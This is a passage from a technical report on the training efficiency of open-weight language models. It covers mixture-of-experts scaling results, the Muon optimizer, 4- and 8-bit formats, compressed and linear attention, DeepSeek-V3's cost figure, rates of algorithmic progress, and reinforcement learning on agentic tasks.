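They also found that the choice of balancing method has little effect on the finished model as long as the settings are reasonable. The main exception was a large fixed bias adjustment, which made results worse in models with 512 or more experts. That may be part of why Moonshot wanted a different method for 896 experts.

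### Moving tokens between chips

A model with trillions of parameters doesn't fit on one chip, so developers put different experts on different chips. At every MoE layer, a token's vector travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. An even load matters for speed as well as for learning, because if one chip receives twice the average number of tokens, the others wait for it and the layer takes about twice as long.

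Traffic between chips grows with the number of experts per token, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. If K3 sent each token's full vector of 7,168 numbers to 16 experts on other chips, it would send about 115,000 numbers per token at every layer. K3 instead compresses the vector to 3,584 numbers before sending it to the routed experts, which halves the traffic. Its shared experts still use the full vector.

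DeepSeek-V3 limited the number of machines that a token's experts could be on. *DeepSeek-V4* drops that limit and instead uses software that moves data for some experts while the chips are computing others, so the chips spend less time waiting.

FLOP counts do not include this communication. Two models with the same training compute can take very different amounts of time to train if the chips spend more time waiting in one case than in the other. Smaller developers who copy a very sparse design therefore need good networking and software as well as chips, and they may benefit less than they would expect from FLOP counts alone.

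### Counting the compute

With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token. The table compares it with other open-weight models by the same rule:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total per active | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
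|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 32 | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2 has over 50 per cent more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but took slightly less compute to train. Kimi K3 has 27 total parameters for each active one, a lower ratio than K2's, even though it activates a smaller share of its experts. It has 104 billion active parameters and uses about three times as much compute per token as K2.

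The rule gives a figure that is somewhat too low because it leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which uses arithmetic but no parameters. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) count this arithmetic exactly in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* and warn that the error is larger for MoE models. The designs they tested used 7 to 17 FLOP per active parameter per token instead of 6, although the best value fell as models grew.

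Comparing V4-Pro with a dense model of the same total size overstates how much compute V4-Pro saved. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on the same tokens, 33 times as much, but it would also perform better because it would use all its parameters on every token. A smaller dense model could match V4-Pro. Comparing V4-Pro with a dense model of the same active size understates the saving. A dense model with 49 billion parameters would need about the same compute as V4-Pro and perform worse, so the saving would appear to be zero.

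The useful comparison is with the dense model that performs equally well, whatever its size. Finding that model takes experiments.

### What controlled experiments have found

Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group made the most direct comparison of MoE and dense models in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured loss, a model's average error in predicting text. They defined efficiency leverage (EL) as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. An EL of 2 means the MoE model needs half as much compute.

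The main experiment kept the compute per token constant and varied only the number of experts to choose from. The share of experts in use ranged from 100 per cent (a dense model) to 0.8 per cent. The sparsest model had the lowest loss at every compute budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Tian and colleagues then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a result from quantities such as size, data and compute. With their fitted numbers filled in, it is approximately:

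EL = (A + 0.0163)ᵉ, where e = 1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀C − 0.117 log₂G + 0.0167 (log₂G)²

A is the share of experts in use, counting shared ones, and C is the training compute. G measures how finely the developer divides the experts, and is higher when the experts are smaller. The logarithms use the bases that reproduce the published predictions. The exponent e is negative for large models, so EL rises as A falls. The best value of G is around 12, and both larger and smaller experts do worse.

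The constant 0.0163 makes the returns diminish. When A is much larger than that, halving it nearly halves the whole bracket. When A is already small, halving it changes little. For C = 10²² FLOP and G = 12, the formula gives these savings:

| Share of experts in use | Predicted saving over a dense model | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 2.4 times | |
| 1 in 8 | 3.6 times | 51% |
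| 1 in 16 | 5.2 times | 46% |
| 1 in 32 | 7.2 times | 39% |
| 1 in 64 | 9.4 times | 30% |
| 1 in 128 | 11.2 times | 20% |

Even with an unlimited number of experts, the saving at this budget would stay below 15 times. Each row requires roughly twice as many expert parameters as the one above it, so memory use roughly doubles while each additional saving gets smaller.

To test the formula on a larger model, Tian and colleagues trained an MoE model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. They trained both on the same trillion tokens. The models' final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the MoE model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model. The dense model used just over seven times as much compute. The MoE model's total parameters were about 20 times its active parameters, so using that ratio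 to estimate the compute saving would have overstated it almost threefold.

This is good evidence for a saving of about seven times at that scale, but it comes from one pair of models. The formula also implies that, for the same design, the saving grows with compute, from 4.5 times at 10²⁰ FLOP to 7.2 times at 10²² and about 14 times at 10²⁵, roughly the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last figure extrapolates to about 2,000 times the compute of the MoE model in the test, and nobody has trained a dense model large enough to check it.

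In an influential 2022 study, Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage disappears in large models. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to the study's use of a fixed amount of training data. They estimate that, for a budget of 10²² FLOP, the best MoE model should train on about 320 billion tokens and the best dense model on 180 billion. If both train on the same amount, the MoE model may be undertrained. MoE models therefore suit a developer who has plenty of text but few chips.

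*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on that model, compares MoE models with one another. Moonshot kept eight routed experts and one shared expert active and varied the total number of experts. At the same loss, a model with a sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than one with a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than one with 16, and 1.15 times less than one with 32. Doubling sparsity from 8 to 16 therefore cut compute by 18 per cent, and doubling it again to 32 cut compute by another 17 per cent. The returns were steady over this range, unlike in Tian and colleagues' formula. Both savings are much smaller than the increase in memory they require.

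A sparsity of 64 did even better in Moonshot's experiments, but the company chose 48 because more experts made the infrastructure more complicated. The experiments used around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, and training K2 took thousands of times more.

The same results suggest that sparsity contributed little to the progress from K2 to K3. Moonshot AI estimates that K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's, through the combined effect of changes to attention, the connections between layers, sparsity, training methods and data. Raising sparsity from 48 to 56 is less than a quarter of a doubling, and at the rate Moonshot measured for K2, it would save only around 4 per cent.

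Li and colleagues tested the widest range of designs, with more than 2,000 training runs on models of up to 6.6 billion total parameters. Loss kept falling up to the highest ratio they tried, at which the experts held 128 times as many parameters as a token used. When they divided a dense model's feed-forward network into several small ones and kept all of them in use, the model got worse, so the gain comes from having more parameters to choose from rather than from splitting up the network.

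Li and colleagues found that adding a shared expert made the model no better and often worse, while Tian and colleagues found that one is usually slightly better than none. Both teams agree that the effect is small, so developers can treat the choice as minor. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose two MoE models use shared experts. The family's models with 32 billion parameters or fewer are dense, including one for mobile phones, where memory is scarce.

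Wan and colleagues tested how much of an MoE model should consist of experts. They trained more than 670 models with up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and found the lowest loss at about 18 to 25 total parameters per active one, with almost no difference within that range. All the models used 8 of 288 routed experts, which capped the ratio at 32. Wan and colleagues varied the ratio by moving parameters between the experts and the rest of the model, and a ratio of 18 to 25 corresponds to having 55 to 77 per cent of the active parameters in the experts. The result doesn't contradict the finding that sparser is better, because it doesn't show that a developer should stop adding experts.

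The experiments suggest that MoE models need several times less compute than dense models, and that very sparse MoE models save a further 13 to 41 per cent compared with less sparse ones. But the experiments all mainly measure loss, and a lower loss does not improve every ability equally.

### Knowledge and reasoning

An expert that is inactive for most tokens can still store facts for the few tokens that need them. It is less obvious how inactive experts would help with a problem that takes many steps of reasoning. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) made this argument precise for very simple models.

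In their reasoning problem, the model has to decide whether a path of exactly two lines connects two given points in a network of points joined by lines. They proved that a one-layer MoE model can't solve it unless its vectors are wide enough, and that the necessary width grows almost in proportion to the number of points. Adding experts doesn't help, because attention has to compress everything relevant about the lines into one vector before any expert sees it, and a vector that is too narrow loses some of that information.

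A dense model whose width equals the number of points can solve the problem. Jelassi and colleagues conclude that a dense model can succeed where an MoE model with the same total number of parameters fails, because the MoE model uses its parameters for experts instead of width. But the lower limit on width doesn't depend on what comes after attention, so it applies to a narrow dense model too. A dense model with the same width as the MoE model and nearly the same compute has no advantage over it. The theorem shows that experts can't replace width in this problem, which is weaker than showing that they harm reasoning.

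In theory, an MoE model needs fewer active parameters than a dense model to memorise data. Suppose a model has to learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random inputs. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, so a dense model needs roughly n parameters to be able to represent any of them, and it uses all of those parameters for every input. An MoE model can divide the inputs among its experts and use only about √(nm) parameters for each input, where m is the width of its vectors. With a million inputs and a width of 100, that is on the order of 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

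Jelassi and colleagues then trained small models on two matching tasks. The first was to memorise a phone book of up to three million made-up names and numbers. How large a book a model could learn depended on its total parameters, and an MoE model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. The second task was to find the shortest path in networks of 50 points that the model had not seen before. Accuracy depended mainly on active parameters, and extra experts helped little.

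Models they trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics showed a similar pattern. MoE models did about as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters on questions about facts, but worse on common-sense and mathematics questions. However, among models that predicted text equally well, MoE models were better on facts and about as good at reasoning. Because an MoE model reaches a given loss with less compute, on this evidence it saves compute on reasoning too, but without the extra benefit it gets on knowledge.

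Nakamura and colleagues found a stronger effect a year later. They trained MoE models with 8 to 256 experts, of which 2 to 16 processed each token, all on the same 125 billion tokens. More experts always lowered the loss and improved results on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, more experts helped up to a point and then made results worse, even though the loss kept falling. Programming tests showed the same pattern. The effect appeared mainly in models with many active parameters, where less sparse designs became better at reasoning.

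Nakamura and colleagues tried two common ways to improve reasoning. They applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems, and separately had each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer. Both raised the scores, but the sparsest models still did worse than less sparse ones.

DeepSeek's two V4 models provide the closest thing to a comparison at the scale of current products. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as V4-Flash and 3.8 times as many active ones, and both were trained on about the same amount of text. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash scores lower on knowledge but reaches comparable results in reasoning if it can generate more tokens before answering. With those extra tokens, it roughly matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning tests. On agent tasks that use tools, Flash matches Pro on several benchmarks but falls behind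 on the hardest.

This fits the idea that total parameters matter most for knowledge. Extra tokens can make up for a smaller model on reasoning tasks, but they can't supply a fact the model never stored. Flash does roughly a quarter of Pro's arithmetic per token, so it can generate almost four times as many tokens with the same compute, ignoring the extra compute that attention needs for longer text. But the comparison is a weak test of sparsity, because Pro has more active parameters as well as more total parameters. Separating the two effects would require models with equal active parameters but different total parameters.

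### Whether the limit comes from the design or the training budget

Nakamura and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness that Tian and colleagues saw in the 2022 study. Every model was trained on 125 billion tokens, so a model with more experts had fewer tokens per parameter. Mathematics results peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters with this much data. A model with 12 billion parameters would have had about 10 tokens for each. Its mathematics results could have been worse because it had too many experts or because it had too little data for each expert, and the experiment can't separate the two.

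Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that more data could make sparser models the better choice for reasoning too. They also found that changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step adjusts the parameters, could open a similar gap between loss and mathematics results, so the gap is not unique to sparse models.

Two other results suggest that data is much of the explanation. Among Li and colleagues' smallest models, with 10 and 20 million active parameters, the MoE versions did worse than the dense ones. When the team trained these models on 20 and 5 times as much data, respectively, the results came close to those of the 50-million-parameter models, where MoE was already better. The training budget was therefore the limit, not the design. The MoE model in Tian and colleagues' test was trained on 57 tokens per total parameter, well above 20, and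 beat the larger dense model on average in both mathematics and programming.

That model also did much worse than the dense model on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, scoring 35.7 to 48.0. Tian and colleagues don't explain the gap, and since the MoE model did better on another test of logical reasoning, it would be unwise to read too much into one result. But models with equal loss and equal average scores can still differ greatly on particular tasks.

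Some of the limit does come from the design. Nakamura and colleagues found that at the same number of tokens per parameter, models that used more experts per token were better at reasoning. A developer can fix this by using more experts per token or wider vectors, but this takes more compute per token. Compute per token did rise between Kimi K2, which has 33 billion active parameters, and K3, which has 104 billion. MoE models therefore save less compute on reasoning than on knowledge, but the experiments don't show a level of reasoning that they can't reach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading closed models of 2025, was a mixture of experts.

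The supply of training text may be a harder limit. DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro were trained on 22 and 21 tokens per total parameter, close to the 20 at which Nakamura and colleagues' models did best, and Kimi K2 was trained on 15. No one has shown that 20 is also best for models this large. If it is, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens, six times as many as V4-Pro, however few parameters it used on each token. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot already described good human-written text as increasingly scarce, so a shortage of data may limit sparser models before routing does.

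## Other ways to get more from training compute

Developers also get more from their chips through better optimizers, shorter number formats, more efficient attention, better data and settings worked out in small test runs. Each of these saves less training compute than a mixture of experts does, but the savings multiply. Moonshot puts the combined gain from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, a year apart, at about 2.5 times.

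Some of these methods make training cheaper, while others make the finished model cheaper to run. The second group doesn't necessarily reduce training costs, but faster generation does lower the cost of reinforcement learning, because the model generates a great deal of text during that stage.

### The Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors on each batch into changes to its parameters. For every parameter, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. AdamW, long the standard optimizer, scales each parameter's change separately, using its recent gradients. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes the changes for a whole matrix of parameters together.

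A change to a matrix is a sum of changes in independent directions, each with its own strength. A few directions usually dominate, so the model learns quickly in those and slowly in the others. Muon makes all the strengths equal, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would all become 1.

Finding the directions exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a short formula that needs only matrix multiplication. In *DeepSeek-V4*'s version, each pass changes a strength σ to aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. Eight passes with a = 3.44 raise small strengths quickly. Two more passes, with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, settle them at 1. For example, one of these final passes turns 0.9 into 1.002.

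Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) reports that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned AdamW more carefully in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) and found that optimizers of Muon's type were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. Part of the gain Moonshot reported may therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline. DeepSeek and Moonshot both use Muon in their largest models, which suggests that they find it worthwhile, but neither has published a full-size AdamW run for comparison.

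Muon can also make training unstable. Attention compares tokens by multiplying their vectors, and under Muon the resulting scores can grow until training breaks down. *Kimi K2* introduces a fix called QK-clip. Each attention layer is made up of parallel units called heads, and when the largest score in a head passes a limit, QK-clip shrinks the parameters that produce it. Moonshot trained K2 with QK-clip on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss. DeepSeek-V4 doesn't need the fix because it rescales the vectors before comparing them. In Kimi K3, Moonshot applies Muon separately to each head.

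### Fewer bits per number

Developers have usually trained language models with 16 bits per number. With 8 bits, each number takes half as much memory and half as much traffic between chips, and recent chips can do up to twice as many multiplications per second. The number of FLOP stays the same, but each one takes less time. Rounding errors are larger, so developers keep the most sensitive calculations in longer formats. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in 8 bits, after tests on smaller models showed a loss within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training.

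The real gain from 8-bit training is smaller than the chips' peak speed suggests. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.664 million GPU-hours, or roughly 340 trillion FLOP per second on each chip. That is about a third of the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its peak with 8-bit numbers. Chips also spend time on communication, memory access and calculations in longer number formats, which 8-bit multiplication does not directly speed up.

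A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so these formats add a shared scale for each small block of numbers. According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate results from the start of post-training. Because the model trains with the rounding in place, it learns to work despite it. This lowers the cost of running K3 and of reinforcement learning, but not of pre-training.

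K3 would take up about 5.6 terabytes if all its parameters were stored at 16 bits. Storing the expert parameters at 4 bits makes it much smaller. If each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, as is standard for this format, each weight takes 4.25 bits, so the 2.7 trillion expert parameters need 1.45 terabytes. The other parameters, at 16 bits, bring the total to 1.56 terabytes, which matches the size of the published weights.

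Speed has improved less. *DeepSeek-V4* also stores its routed experts in 4 bits, but its developers note that existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. They estimate that future chips could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

### Compressed and sparse attention

In standard attention, each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The model compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and takes an average of their values, weighted by how well the keys match the query. It caches the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. Both the cache and the work per token grow with the length of the text, so the millionth token needs a thousand times as many comparisons as the thousandth.

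DeepSeek-V4 shortens the list of entries that a token has to read. In many of its layers, attention works in three steps:

1. The layer merges the keys and values of every m neighbouring tokens into one entry, using learned weights.
2. A small component that works in 4 bits scores the merged entries for the current token.
3. Full attention reads only the k entries with the highest scores, plus the most recent tokens in uncompressed form.

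If m were 4 and k were 1,000, a token at the end of a million-token text would read 1,000 merged entries instead of a million separate ones. The small component would still score 250,000 entries, so the computation still grows with the length of the text, but much more slowly. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and read all the entries.

With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27 per cent of the FLOP per token and 10 per cent of the cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, uses. The smaller V4-Flash uses 10 per cent of the FLOP and 7 per cent of the cache. On short texts, attention accounts for little of the compute, and V4-Pro probably needs more compute per token than V3.2 because it has about a third more active parameters.

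### Linear attention

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Moonshot uses in most of Kimi K3's layers, replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that each attention head stores a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers. For every new token, the head does four things:

1. It fades the matrix, multiplying each of the 128 rows by its own factor between 0 and 1.
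2. It looks up the value that the matrix now returns for the token's key, and removes a share β of it.
3. It writes the same share of the token's own value under that key.
4. It multiplies the matrix by the token's query to produce the output.

If the matrix returns 5 for a key and the new value is 9, a β of 1 changes the stored value to 9, and a β of 0.5 changes it to 7. Each token takes the same amount of computation, whether it is the tenth or the millionth.

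The drawback of a fixed amount of memory is that after 128 tokens, the keys have to overlap, and the head can no longer return each earlier value exactly. K3 therefore uses KDA, which keeps a fixed-size summary, in 69 of its 93 layers. The other 24 use full attention, with compressed keys and values, and keep a complete record of the text. DeepSeek-V4 instead keeps a shortened record of the whole text.

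The sizes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* give the following cache for one text, compared with the same model if all 93 layers used full attention:

| Length of text | Full attention in every layer | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.11 GB | 0.26 GB |
| 10,000 tokens | 1.1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 10.7 GB | 3.0 GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 107 GB | 28 GB |

K3's cache is larger for texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens. The saving cannot exceed 93/24, or 3.9 times, because the cache of the 24 full-attention layers keeps growing as the text gets longer.

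KDA does not seem to make models worse. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Their modified version of KDA did about as well as the standard version and better than ordinary Transformers, which use full attention throughout. They also proved that a single update in standard KDA can't represent a rotation, which one layer needs to follow something that cycles through several states. Allowing negative fading factors and a β of up to 2 removes this limit but reduces speed by 3 to 4 per cent. The trained models were far smaller than K3, so the results are only weak evidence about quality at K3's scale.

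Most of the savings from both designs come when the model is in use. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka sees the same trend towards models that are more efficient to run in K3, DeepSeek-V4 and other recent models. Pre-training gains less because it uses shorter texts. According to Neurohive, Moonshot trained K3 on texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens during pre-training and went up to a million only in a final stage. Reinforcement learning gains more, because an attempt at a long task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

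The new designs also need new software. KDA's rule processes tokens one at a time, which leaves most of a chip's matrix hardware idle. Moonshot rewrote it to process 16 tokens at a time, so a million-token text takes 62,500 sequential steps instead of a million. DeepSeek's software for overlapping communication with computation made its models run 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast in general use, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as generating text for reinforcement learning.

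### More learning from each token

Good text is scarce, so developers also try to get more out of each token. Training on the same text helps less with each repetition. *Kimi K2* describes using another language model to rewrite a text in different styles and from different perspectives instead. Moonshot compared the two approaches using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A model trained ten times on the original texts scored 23.8, and one trained once on each of ten different rewrites scored 28.9.

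Rewriting text takes compute and can introduce errors. Moonshot rewrote each collection of text at most twice for K2. If sparser models need more tokens, as the experiments on MoE reasoning suggest, rewriting could matter more as models grow.

Another method trains the model to predict the next two tokens instead of just the next one. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in a small model trained on AMD's chips. An extra layer predicts the second token, and its error counts 30 per cent as much as the error on the first token early in training and 10 per cent as much later. The model doesn't need the extra layer after training. DeepSeek-V3 and V4 use the same technique.

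Data is harder to copy than the other methods. Moonshot published how it collected K3's training data but not the data itself. Liu and colleagues published their data mixtures and training code, but their model has only 16 billion parameters and is far from the frontier.

### Settings from small runs

A learning rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high can make training fail. The best value depends on the model's size and the amount of data, and no one can afford to train a very large model several times to find it.

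Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, found a learning rate for a 155-billion-parameter MoE model in two steps. They first used a rule that lowers the learning rate of most weight matrices in proportion to the model's width, so a model eight times as wide uses an eighth of the rate for those matrices. With this rule, the rate (before the adjustment) that was best for a model with 0.6 billion parameters was also best for models with up to 30.7 billion, whereas without it the best rate shifted as the models grew.

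They then trained small models with different learning rates and recorded which rate was best after various amounts of data. The logarithm of the best rate was almost linear in the logarithm of the number of tokens, so they extended the line to 10 trillion tokens. The small runs took about 1 per cent of the final model's compute. A conventional search over both model size and data would have taken nearly five times as much compute as those runs.

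That saves only about 4 per cent of the final run's compute, but a bad setting could have wasted much more. Training was stable and the model performed well, although a single full-size run can't show whether another learning rate would have worked better. The method also leaves out other important settings, including the number of layers and the batch size.

Careful tuning also matters for measuring progress. When Moonshot compared two schedules for lowering the learning rate during training, each worked best with quite different settings. Using the same settings for both would have favoured whichever schedule those settings suited better. Published gains from any new method can be overstated for the same reason.

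### Kimi K3's 2.5-fold claim

The 2.5-fold gain that Moonshot AI reports for K3 over K2 is a saving in training compute. According to Neurohive, Moonshot measured loss on text held back from training, and K3's design and training methods reached the same loss as K2's with about 2.5 times fewer FLOP. The figure doesn't include savings from shorter number formats, which don't change the FLOP count, or from running the finished model.

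K3 still took about 3.2 times as much compute per token as K2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If Moonshot had trained both models on the same number of tokens, K3 would have had about 3.2 × 2.5 = 8 times K2's effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that increase came from using more compute.

Part of the gain comes from a new way to connect layers, called Attention Residuals. Normally, each layer receives the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. With Attention Residuals, each layer gives those outputs different weights. K3 applies the weights to blocks of 12 layers to save memory.

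Moonshot's earlier papers allow a rough breakdown of the improvement. *Kimi Linear* (2025) puts the training saving from KDA at about 1.16 times, and *Attention Residuals* (2026) puts that from the new connections at about 1.25 times. Greater sparsity probably adds around 4 per cent. If these gains multiply, they come to 1.5 times, which leaves about 1.7 times for data, settings and everything else. These remaining changes, which outsiders can't see, may therefore account for the largest part of the improvement.

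A gain of 2.5 times is plausible, since individual changes often bring small improvements. In controlled tests on 200 billion tokens, for example, Liu and colleagues found that adding gates to attention raised the average benchmark score from 49.9 to 50.3. Rearranging the layers to overlap communication with computing then made training 12.7 per cent faster, with no loss of quality.

Nobody outside Moonshot AI can check the total, however. Tim Rots independently rebuilt the design from Moonshot's report and matched its parameter counts to within 0.1 per cent, but had to choose values for nine settings missing from the report's main architecture table. Rots could not reproduce K3's training or benchmark scores, partly because Moonshot has not released its training texts or in-house tests. A saving measured by loss also depends on which text is held back from training to measure it. If K3's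 training data resembles that text more closely than K2's did, the loss will fall by more than the model's general ability improves.

### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers

In its V3 report, DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, 2.664 million went to pre-training, 119,000 to training on longer texts and 5,000 to post-training. The figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments, failed runs and the purchase of the chips, which DeepSeek owned rather than rented.

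The $5.6 million figure is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating V3's final training run with every decision already made, but it is far below the cost of developing the model. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had servers worth about $1.6 billion in total. That is nearly 300 times as much, but the servers also supported other models, the company's users and the fund's trading, so only part of their cost belongs to V3.

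Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models rather than on the final training runs of released ones. If DeepSeek's proportions were similar, V3's full computing cost was at least several times the $5.6 million cost of its final run, not counting salaries. DeepSeek has not published the total.

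An open developer that learns from others' published results can skip some of those experiments. It still has to test the methods in its own design and pay for the experiments that fail.

### How fast efficiency improves

The usual estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the rate had risen to about four times a year. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain between July 2025 and July 2026 is within the paper's range, so K3 is not evidence that open developers are improving efficiency unusually fast.

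These rates may not apply to small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Experiments that removed important innovations from small models one at a time accounted for less than a tenfold gain. According to the literature, innovations that weren't tested multiplied that by less than 10, for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

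Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes, and found that loss fell faster with compute in Transformers. Suppose an older design's loss is proportional to C^(−α) and a newer one's to C^(−β), where C is compute and β is larger than α. Switching to the newer design then reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor proportional to C^(β/α − 1), which grows with the size of the run. If β is 10 per cent larger than α, a thousand times more compute doubles this factor.

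Extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the experimental results account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to Transformers. Many other innovations gave about the same saving at every model size tested. Over 11 years, a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5 times a year, while a gain of less than 100-fold is below about 1.5 times a year. The estimate for large models is uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments, but the gains differ enough between small and large models to matter.

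A small developer can therefore adopt the same published methods as a large one and gain less from them. This seems true of mixture of experts too, since its predicted saving grows with compute. Small experiments also underrate methods that work better at scale and may overrate others, as the shrinking advantage of Muon-type optimizers suggests. Small developers lack the compute to check a method at full size. DeepSeek and Moonshot are large enough to avoid most of this problem, but a university or a start-up with a few hundred chips is not.

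If efficiency improved by a factor of 2.5 each year, a developer whose compute stayed at a tenth of a rival's current level would need about two and a half years to match the rival's current effective compute. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 each year, it would need almost six years.

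## Post-training and learning from stronger models

Post-training can improve a model within months. Just over three months after Kimi K3 launched, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with the same number of parameters. Nearly all of that gain probably came from post-training, much of it reinforcement learning (RL) on long tasks. Anthropic and US officials accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones. There is fairly good evidence that this happened on a large scale, but it does not show how much this training helped Chinese models catch up.

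### How RL on agentic tasks works

To train a model on agentic tasks, a developer first builds environments. Each one has a task, a sandbox (an isolated simulated computer to do it on) and a way to score the result. The task might be to fix a fault in a program, with automatic tests providing the score. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts each task several times. In each attempt it writes some reasoning, uses a tool such as a terminal, reads the result and continues until it finishes or runs out of steps.
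2. A program or another model scores each attempt.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for the same task.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

DeepSeek uses a method of this kind called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The original version gives attempt i the weight Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s, where rᵢ is the attempt's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores for that task. If one of four attempts succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the success has a weight of 1.73 and each failure has a weight of −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need many tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

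The attempts take a lot of compute. If a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at a task, each 200,000 tokens long, generating the text takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token and learning from it takes another six. The task therefore needs about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, ignoring attention. A million such tasks would need almost as much compute as Kimi K2's entire pre-training. The model also gets only one score per attempt, whereas in pre-training it gets a correction at every token.

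Each attempt needs its own sandbox. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot created 51.2 million of them from 1.5 million disk images while training and evaluating K3. K3's agents crashed ordinary containers, which share the core of the host's operating system, so Moonshot used small virtual machines instead. A sandbox can spend 98 per cent of its time waiting for the model to compute its next step. Moonshot's software can pause it to free its processor and memory, then resume it in 49 milliseconds.

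Long attempts are also more likely to be interrupted. Chips fail, and DeepSeek's scheduler can stop any job to make room for a more urgent one. Restarting interrupted attempts from scratch would bias training towards short answers. With a 10 per cent chance of interruption each hour, 90 per cent of one-hour attempts would finish on the first try, but only 35 per cent of ten-hour attempts would. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that records every token as the model generates it, so that an interrupted attempt can resume where it stopped.

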